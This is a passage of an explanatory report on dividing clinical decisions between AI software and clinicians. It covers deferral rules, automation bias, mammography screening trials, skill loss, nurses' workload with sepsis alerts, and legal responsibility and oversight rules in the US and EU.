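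The rule changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose all the software's errors on clear scans are missed cancers, all the radiologist's are needless recalls, and a missed cancer does 20 times as much harm as a needless recall. The software's expected harm per 100 scans is then equivalent to 20 needless recalls. The radiologist's is equivalent to 0.5, or 2.5 counting her time, so she should now read the clear scans too.

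A hospital seldom knows *P* for a particular kind of case. To estimate it, the hospital would need many cases of that kind that clinicians had judged without the software. Average accuracy across all cases is not enough, because a radiologist who is less accurate than the software overall may still be more accurate on scars. A radiologist's time is also scarcer when one person covers the whole hospital at night than when a full day team is working.

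Researchers usually test deferral by simulation. They collect the decisions that people and software made separately on old cases, then use the person's decision in cases the software would have deferred and the software's decision in the rest. This assumes that people decide the same way when they know the software has deferred to them as they do without the software.

### What clinicians do when the model defers

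Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read cases based on real patients whose breathing had failed, and decided for each patient whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

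All the clinicians had three cases without software, then six with it. One group of 125 saw the model's scores for all three conditions. For the other 134, the software replaced scores that were likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you" and showed the rest. Before continuing, this second group had to confirm that a deferral meant the patient might or might not have the condition.

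The table covers only the predictions that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, about 90% of which were wrong.

| | No software | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who were treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who were not treated for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

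A simulation would have predicted 62% accuracy with the predictions withheld. In practice, withholding them recovered only five of the 12 percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them. The remaining seven-point gap could be due to chance, but there was a statistically significant rise in missed treatments. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, 11 more went without it than when clinicians had no software.

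Withholding the predictions was still better than showing them, because it prevented the unnecessary treatments and left missed treatments about the same. The other scores on the screen, which were about 91% accurate, may also have helped clinicians with the other conditions.

Despite the check on their understanding, some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible scores drew clinicians' attention to the other conditions. For example, if the model rates pneumonia as likely and defers on heart failure, a clinician already has one explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may not look for another.

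Clinicians seem to have become worse at recognising who needed treatment, rather than more reluctant to treat in general. General reluctance should also have reduced unnecessary treatments, but they stayed at about 40%. However, the estimates of unnecessary treatment are very imprecise.

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by two points among those who had. Experience may teach clinicians what a deferral means. However, the study was too small to test this properly, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

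The cases without software always came first, so tiredness may have added to the later errors. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. Software on a ward would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so it would show some harmful ones and hide more of the useful ones. The results may apply only when software defers on part of a case. Jabbour and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people doing a wildlife conservation task saw either the software's whole answer or nothing. In that experiment, deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

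For the deferral rule, *P* should therefore be the person's error after a deferral, which may be higher than that of someone working alone. In the third scan above, the radiologist's error was 8%. If the deferral raised it by seven points, her error plus the cost of her time would be 17%. The software's error was 15%, so in that case it should keep the scan.

### How Sweden divided mammogram reading

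Breast screening is the best-tested example of dividing decisions between software and clinicians. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than one in 100 shows cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used software to assign low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

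Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next round. The figures for cancers found at screening and for workload come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

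| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Change in reading workload | −44% | – |

According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of mammograms went to a single reader. This division lowered the average number of readings per woman from two to about 1.1, reducing the reading workload by about 45%.

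The trial was designed to show that this saving did not lead to many more missed cancers, and it narrowly succeeded. The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept an upper limit below 1.20. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance.

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the software group, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings (interval cancers). In the whole group, that is about 75 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the additional cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those exposes women to treatment they do not need. The trial did not measure this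 kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The gain in sensitivity has the same ambiguity, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% (6.4 ÷ 8.16). About two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not the women with those cancers benefited.

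The software both sorted the mammograms and marked them, and the trial also cannot separate the effects of the two. Sorting explains the saved work, but the marks may explain many of the additional cancers found. The radiologists were mostly experienced and used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. The reader experiments on automation bias suggest that less experienced readers might have more trouble with cancers the software misses. Gommers said the study did not support replacing health professionals with AI.

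### Software that clears mammograms alone

In Sweden, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes a Spanish trial, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, that tested letting software clear low-risk mammograms without any human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. All 31,301 women also had ordinary double reading, so radiologists could still find a cancer that the software had missed.

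Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls for further tests rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5% but wrongly describes this as within the limit. These rates mean seven more recalls per 1,000 women for one more cancer, which is close to the trial's usual ratio of recalls to cancers. The recall rate rose with standard mammograms but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of breast imaging.

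The right division also depends on what a screening service lacks most. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of dividing the work, using mammograms from 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. The table compares four of them with ordinary double reading.

| Role of the software | Cancers found | Recalls | Readings by people |
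|---|---|---|---|
| Sends cases that both readers cleared for another look | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Replaces the second reader if it and the first reader both see no need for recall | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Does both of these | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
| Replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |

The researchers used only the first arrangement on patients. The software flagged 1,345 mammograms that two readers had cleared. A further review led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 cancers, or one for every 122 reviews. Most reviews took 30 seconds or less. The most common reason for dismissing a flag was that an earlier mammogram looked much the same.

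The other three rows rely at least partly on simulation, which assumes that radiologists read the same way however the work is divided. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. A first reader who knows that no colleague will check her might recall more women to be safe, or might clear doubtful cases because the software will process them too. The workload saving also depends on local practice. For the combined arrangement, it is 31% if one person reviews each flagged case and 19% if three do. The software was also unable to process about one in ten mammograms.

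Two non-randomised comparisons from routine use gave encouraging results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the number of cancers found per 1,000 screenings rose from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark after radiologists began using AI, while recalls fell by about a fifth. In Germany, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were similar.

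A division that works at one hospital may need new thresholds at another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. A radiologist who is advised by the software may notice if it starts to flag too many scans. But if the software clears scans alone and starts to flag too few, the problem may go unnoticed until women whose scans it cleared are diagnosed with cancer before their next screening.

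England is starting with the more cautious division, in which a specialist will still see every scan. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces a three-year trial of nearly 700,000 women to find out whether one specialist instead of two can read most mammograms.

### Do people and software do better together?

The best-known evidence on combining people and AI comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The shortfall was small (standardised difference −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and better than the person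 alone when the person was. They also did worse in decision tasks than in tasks such as writing.

Such a loss occurs in the earlier example, where the doctor adopted most of the software's diagnoses, right or wrong. Her accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, but the software alone was right in 90% of cases. To do better than the software, she must be able to tell when it is wrong. If she adopted 90% of its correct diagnoses and only 40% of its wrong ones, her accuracy would be 91.5%.

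Newer medical studies mostly fit this pattern. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists became more accurate with AI but were still wrong more often than the AI predictions they saw. Physicians using GPT-4 also scored well below GPT-4 alone, while doctors in the Spanish simulation did about as well as their assistant alone.

The screening trials are not clear exceptions, because they compared the combination of radiologists and software with two radiologists. The Swedish trial had no group in which software read alone, so the combination may have done better than two radiologists but worse than the software would have done alone.

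The screening trials also differed from most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, which gave people advice and let them decide how much to use. In screening, a rule fixed in advance determines how many people read each image, so part of the benefit does not depend on anyone's judgement of the software. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested another such rule on old mammograms. Combining the radiologists' and the software's decisions in uncertain cases gave an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for radiologists alone. However, those radiologists found only about 55% of cancers without help, which left a lot of room for improvement.

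Combining people and software helps most when they make different mistakes. In Scotland, the software's flags led to the detection of 11 cancers that two readers had missed. In the pathology trial, people and software often failed on the same slides, where neither could correct the other.

A higher average score is not enough reason to let software decide alone. In the GPT-4 trial, someone had already examined the patients and written up the findings, which is much of the work of diagnosis. Software that is better on average may still be worse on a recognisable minority of cases, which the deferral rule is meant to send to a person.

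### When clinicians lose practice

Any division of work that sends cases to a person assumes that the person can still handle them. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, tested whether doctors' own skills decline once they routinely use AI. Four endoscopy centres in Poland had introduced software that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after.

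The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had recorded.

The study did not assign patients or periods at random, and Sánchez points out that the season, the mix of patients or a trend already under way could explain the drop. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may also have differed from those examined before it. For example, if doctors used the software mainly for patients they thought likely to have polyps, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts. Doctors who expect the software to point out polyps may simply look less carefully without it, and they could correct that habit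 faster than they could regain a lost skill.

Even if the decline is real, patients as a group could benefit. In two randomised trials, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 14 and 9 percentage points. If those gains and the six-point loss applied to the same doctors, total detection would rise if they used the software in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. Patients examined without it would be worse off, for instance during a breakdown or at a clinic that could not afford it.

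Lost practice can also change which cases the deferral rule sends to the radiologist. Suppose her error on scans with scars rises from 8% to 14% because she now reads so few scans. Adding 2 percentage points for her time brings the total to 16%. The software's error on these scans is 15%, so under the rule it should keep them too, which gives her even less practice. The hospital follows the rule correctly at each step, but ends up with a radiologist who is less able to take over when the software fails.

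How much practice radiologists lose depends on how the work is divided. In the Swedish arrangement, they still read many ordinary mammograms. In the Spanish one, they read only about a third of all mammograms, and cancer is roughly three times as common in that third as in the whole set. They would see nearly as many cancers as before but far fewer normal breasts, and nobody knows how that would affect their judgement over several years.

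Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test how clinicians perform without AI. One way is to switch the software off for a random tenth of colonoscopies. If the software adds 14 percentage points to detection, about 1.4 fewer patients per 100 colonoscopies would have an adenoma detected. A single hospital would also need a long time to get a clear result. The Polish study included 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, and its estimate was still too imprecise to show whether the drop was closer to two points or ten.

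## Workload, authority and legal responsibility

Software can produce a sepsis alert in a fraction of a second, but somebody then has to read the chart, find the doctor, explain the concern and record the outcome. Hospitals often give this work to nurses, who have little control over how many alerts arrive or what happens after they pass one on.

### The work behind a sepsis alert

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had tried pop-up alerts in its electronic record, but staff cancelled 86% of them. In its next system, Sepsis Watch, a rapid response nurse in another part of the hospital watched all emergency patients on a tablet, and emergency doctors did not receive the alerts. If the software rated a patient as high risk, or the patient already met the criteria for sepsis, the nurse read the chart and phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible. If the doctor agreed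 that sepsis was likely, the nurse kept checking that the patient received the tests and treatment.

Sandhu and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians, starting four months after the launch. The nurses had worked out their own ways to make the calls bearable. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes, and asked whether it was a good time to talk. Some mentioned a detail from the chart early in the call to show they had looked into the case.

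In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) use the term "repair work" for restoring the relations between people in a hospital that new software disrupts, which somebody has to do before the software can be useful. At Duke, nurses who had never met the emergency doctors now had to phone them about a diagnosis. Royer (2020), summarizing *Repairing Innovation*, writes that this reversed the usual hierarchy and caused tension at first. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue such work, while the people who build the model get the credit.

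At Duke's threshold for high risk, about 20% of alerts were true, so nurses had to follow up about five alerts to find one true case. If each alert took a nurse ten minutes of reading and a two-minute call to a doctor, finding a true case would take about an hour of nursing time and ten minutes of a doctor's. The earlier pop-ups had probably taken less time per alert, because front-line staff cancelled most of them.

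Doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that calls from a nurse got their attention and were less tiring than pop-ups. They also found the calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new. One said ordering a blood culture reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. After each call, the attending physician still had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse and pass on the message.

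Some nurses enjoyed the role and took pride in the detective work, and one preferred it to the physical work of the unit. The interviews may make the system look somewhat better than it was, because four of the 15 participants had helped to develop it and several of the researchers were named inventors of the model. Hospital managers believed that Sepsis Watch had greatly improved care. But Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the regular phone calls had improved care by keeping sepsis on doctors' minds, in which case a hospital that bought the software without the nurses might gain little.

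### Extra tasks and corrections

In November 2026, the AI Now Institute, a US policy research centre, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a much more critical account of nurses' work with AI. It opens with a night shift worked by "Susan", a composite character based on real nurses' experiences. A remote "virtual nurse" interrupts Susan with an alert about a patient at risk of falling. Susan later checks AI-written chart summaries and suggested orders for mistakes and proposes corrections.

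Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states between April and June, and a workshop with about 60 nurses in September, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United, a union that Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes as far more opposed to AI at work than many other unions. Wells and Park themselves blame understaffing on cost-cutting, reject the idea of a nursing shortage, and argue that asking whether a tool meets technical benchmarks is not enough.

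Wells and Park acknowledge that this method can show what kinds of extra work exist, but not how common they are. They also left out older scores that add up points by fixed rules, so their account omits part of the alert load on many wards.

HCA Healthcare, a hospital company whose scheduling software the report criticises, replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable measure of the software's effects. It also disputed a Missouri nurse's claim that nobody at his facility could change the schedules the software published, saying that its nursing leaders could change or override them when patients' needs required it. Both accounts could be true if the leaders have this power but staff have never seen them use it.

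A survey of 202 US nurses by Black Book Research in August 2026 gives some idea of how widespread the extra work is. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports these results:

| Nurses who said that | Share |
|---|---|
| AI tools had added tasks without removing old ones | 63% |
| They wrote extra documentation to explain exceptions | 57% |
| They spent more time checking or correcting AI outputs | 55% |
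| They used workarounds to reduce alerts | 49% |
| They felt safe overriding AI | 38% |

Even if the 202 nurses were a random sample, each figure could be off by about seven percentage points. The questions also covered staffing software and automatic note-taking, so the extra work does not all come from alerts.

About half of the nurses (52%) had changed when they documented care, or the order in which they gave it, to avoid negative flags. This could make risk scores less accurate. The CONCERN score, for example, treats frequent measurements and notes as signs that a nurse is worried. If nurses time their notes to avoid flags from other software, the score will partly reflect that instead of worry.

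Leaders of the profession are less hostile to the technology than the union is. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, said in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) that developers often build tools without nurses, which can make nursing more burdensome. But Goettl was enthusiastic about sepsis models that detect gradual changes, such as a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours. Goettl wants hospitals to consult both nurses who specialize in clinical software, because they know how an alert moves through the record, and triage nurses, who know what happens when one arrives halfway through assessing a patient.

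### Responsibility without authority

The person who answers an alert usually controls only a small part of the process that produced it.

| Decision | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|
| What data the model uses | Vendor or developer |
| Where to set the threshold | Hospital |
| Who receives the alert, and whether repeats are silenced | Hospital |
| Whether staff must check every alert | Hospital |
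| What the nurse finds at the bedside | Nurse |
| Whether to start treatment | Doctor, or a protocol that a doctor has approved |

At Duke, nurses had to call about every high-risk patient but could not diagnose or treat sepsis themselves. Doctors sometimes asked why the software had flagged a patient, and the nurses could not say because the model's output included no reasons. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that doctors she did not work with would not welcome pressure from her to start antibiotics. Another never argued when a doctor disagreed, because the doctor had seen the patient in person rather than on a screen.

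The hospital later stopped requiring nurses to call when doctors had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis. This removed some of the least useful calls without changing the model. Only the hospital could waive these calls, because a nurse who skipped them without its permission would have broken the rules.

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate each one, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the systems. This does not answer Mitchell's complaint, because a nurse who is free to decide what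 an alert means may still be required to spend time on it.

National Nurses United, a union, surveyed its members about whether they could change or override software's ratings of patients. Advisory Board (2024) reports that, where software predicted patients' outcomes and risks, 40% of nurses said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement. In National Nurses United's *Risky Business*, 29% said they could not override software that rated how much care patients needed. These self-reports do not show what the hospitals' written policies were.

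Hospitals have good reasons not to let staff edit a risk score. If nurses could change it, the hospital could no longer tell how well the model performed, and colleagues would not know whether a score of 70 came from the software or from a person. But a nurse who disagrees with a score should still be able to record the disagreement where the doctor will see it, and to act on that disagreement.

### When a protocol turns an alert into an order

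An alert carries more authority when a hospital attaches a protocol to it. Scientific American describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, where an elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with very low blood pressure. The system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

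Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital would not discuss the case, but said AI supports rather than replaces its staff's judgement.

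Even if the hospital's policy allowed Hart to refuse, he had to refuse a senior colleague while a very sick patient waited. The outcome also depended on a doctor being close enough to hear. A protocol could deal with this by listing the patients for whom the standard treatment is dangerous and naming a doctor who must settle disagreements at once.

Union agreements can give nurses a say before a hospital introduces new software. At UC Davis Health in California, the nurses' contract allowed their union to request a formal discussion with management about BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, asked how well the sensor worked on different body types and how fast nurses had to respond to its alerts. She said managers had few clear answers. The contract secured a meeting, but a right to discuss the device is much weaker than a right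 to reject it or override its alerts.

The hospital went ahead with a pilot and dropped the sensor after about a year. Beebe said nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device did. The hospital similarly said the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. Answering the nurses' questions earlier might have spared them a year of vague alerts, although the pilot also produced the evidence for stopping.

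### The human who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with complex automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When such a system fails, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

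Suppose a hospital lowers its sepsis threshold, and a nurse's alerts rise from five to 15 per shift. She dismisses one that turns out to be correct, and the patient dies. The patient's record shows that she dismissed the alert and when. The decision to lower the threshold is in committee minutes from eight months earlier, and the other 14 alerts are in other patients' charts. An investigator who starts with the dead patient's record will find the nurse's mistake first and may never look for the committee's decision or the other alerts.

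Lawton and colleagues, in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that decision support can reduce a clinician's role to quickly checking the software's advice while leaving the clinician legally accountable for the result. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, add that disagreeing with the software takes more work than agreeing. In their example, software flags a lump in the thyroid that a doctor believes is a harmless cyst. If she accepts the finding, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may face a lawsuit if the software was right.

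Human review is also a weak safeguard if the reviewer tends to miss the software's errors, as many clinicians did in the experiments on automation bias. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that leaving final responsibility with the physician no longer fits how modern medicine works. Price would keep the clinician in the process but wants policymakers to set standards that account for variation in people and circumstances.

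The opposing view is that patients are safer when a named person has to answer for each decision. According to a commentary in AJMC (2025), "Models cannot testify. Someone must own the choice." A harmed patient can ask a doctor to explain what happened, and a licensing board can discipline the doctor. If responsibility were spread among a vendor, a hospital committee and several clinicians, each could blame the others. Personal responsibility may also make people check more carefully, and Hart's refusal is the kind of behaviour it is supposed to encourage.

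The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Whether it is reasonable to hold someone responsible depends on whether they had the time, information and authority to do better. Hart could see the catheter and knew what it meant, so he can reasonably be held responsible for noticing it. The same is not true of a nurse expected to answer 15 alerts in an hour, if nobody could check more than ten. A hospital can keep a named clinician responsible for the decision at the bedside and also name the person responsible for the threshold, the number of alerts and the staff available to check them.

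### Ignoring a true alert

In the United States, a patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard, and caused harm as a result. That standard is roughly what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same situation. An alert is evidence about that situation but does not set the standard by itself.

Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert at 6 pm, and the patient goes into septic shock at midnight. That the alert was right does not prove she was negligent. At Tufts, about six in seven such alerts were false, and a competent nurse could have good reasons to doubt one. Her position is strong if she went to the bedside, found the patient well, and wrote down what she saw. It is much weaker if she chose "not clinically relevant" from a menu without checking on the patient. The patient's lawyers would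 also have to show that treatment at 6 pm would probably have prevented the harm.

This is why documentation matters so much to staff and adds to their workload. If a nurse spent two minutes explaining each of the roughly 120 false alerts that the Tufts model would produce per 1,000 stays, the explanations would take about four hours. Most of these explanations would never matter, but nobody can predict which ones will.

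Experiments suggest that an ignored warning counts against a clinician. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often if AI had detected the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong weakened this effect in some versions of the case. A hospital could therefore use its alerts' PPV to help defend its staff, but it might then be asked why it sent them so many false alerts.

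### Following a false alert

If Hart had followed the instruction and the fluid had filled the woman's lungs, the alert would have been a poor defence, because a competent nurse could see the catheter. The hospital or the vendor would be a more natural target for a legal claim if the mistake had been invisible at the bedside, for example because the software had used another patient's laboratory result.

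In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, about 2,000 US adults judged doctors who had received treatment advice from AI and whose patients had come to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants blamed doctors less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce blame. This gives doctors who are worried about lawsuits a reason to follow software that recommends standard care.

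Both experiments used short written cases about doctors. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and many cases never reach a jury. Neither experiment included a case about a nurse who had received dozens of alerts that day.

Fear of blame can change treatment even if no one ever sues. Doctors at Duke worried at first that they could face a malpractice suit if they decided not to treat a flagged patient who later developed sepsis. In the earlier example of the threshold formula, antibiotics were worth starting at a 30% chance of sepsis, which means that the harm of unnecessary treatment and the benefit of necessary treatment are in the ratio 3 to 7. If a doctor counts untreated sepsis as twice as bad because she might be sued, her threshold falls to 3 ÷ (3 + 14), or about 18%. If she counts it as four times as bad, her threshold falls to 3 ÷ (3 + 28), or about 10%. The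 average patient with an alert at Tufts had a 14.5% chance of sepsis, so with a 10% threshold she would treat that patient because of the alert alone.

### Hospitals and vendors

A US hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, although many hospital doctors are not employees. Patients can also sue a hospital over its own failures, such as unsafe staffing or a badly designed protocol. In principle, a lawyer could therefore argue that a hospital was negligent if it knowingly required its staff to check more alerts than they could.

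Vendors, who are further from the patient, can argue that their software only informs the clinician's decision, and their contracts with hospitals often limit their financial liability. Developers also protect themselves through their instructions. In the information sheet for its sepsis model, Duke told staff that the model was not a diagnostic tool and that they should weigh its output with other clinical information. This is sound medical advice, but it also leaves clinicians responsible if the output misleads them.

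Hospitals and vendors could reduce false alerts but have only a weak legal reason to do so. Each false alert takes up a nurse's time, while a missed case may lead to a lawsuit against the hospital or vendor, so a low alert threshold can look like the safer choice for them. McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025) describes a brief in which researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas warn that the way hospitals are introducing AI tools could worsen physicians' burnout and make errors harder to prevent.

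### What US federal rules ask of the clinician

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely mainly on them. The human reviewer is therefore part of the legal reason for exempting the software.

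This condition is hard to meet in an emergency. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated software that warns of sepsis as a device, partly because urgent decisions leave little time for independent review. In January 2026 the agency revised the guidance and relaxed its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation. Some sepsis software does go through device review, and the FDA has cleared one such model, TREWS. However, Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that many risk scores in emergency departments are developed locally and are unregulated.

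The legal test covers whether a clinician can review one recommendation, but not whether she can review 40 in a shift. Software could meet this test on paper by listing the reasons for every alert and still produce far more alerts than anyone has time to read.

A separate federal transparency rule, issued in December 2023, required developers of certified electronic records to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, starting in January 2025. This information includes a tool's purpose, the data used to train it, and the results of tests of its accuracy and fairness. The rule did not require nurses or doctors to read the information. The information could help a hospital choose a threshold, but the rule set no limit on the number of alerts. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the disclosure requirements.

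### Human oversight in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI. This category includes AI that is part of a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, which covers much diagnostic software. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Hospitals that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

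A hospital would find it hard to argue that a nurse has the "authority" to oversee a sepsis model if she can neither stop an alert nor get a doctor to respond to one. The Act does not specify how many alerts one person can oversee, but a hospital that sends her far more than she can check is arguably failing to give her "support".

These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. The duties also do not settle who pays when something goes wrong. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, points out that the Act requires monitoring and traceable records but leaves open how to divide responsibility among the clinician, the developer and the hospital. Gitau recommends designs that make disagreement easy and audits that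 reveal patterns of error.

### State laws on clinical AI

US states have mostly regulated particular uses of AI. Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* describes a wave of state bills, some of which would limit insurers' use of AI to process claims or require a human to review any refusal to pay for care. California law already requires, since January 2025, that a licensed physician or other qualified health professional, not software alone, make an insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary.

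That law protects patients from decisions made without a person, but it does not concern hospital alerts. A Texas law in force since September 2025 relates more directly to patient care. Health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must tell their patients and review the records that the AI creates. The duty falls on the practitioner, however many records there are, and the law does not require employers to provide time for the review.
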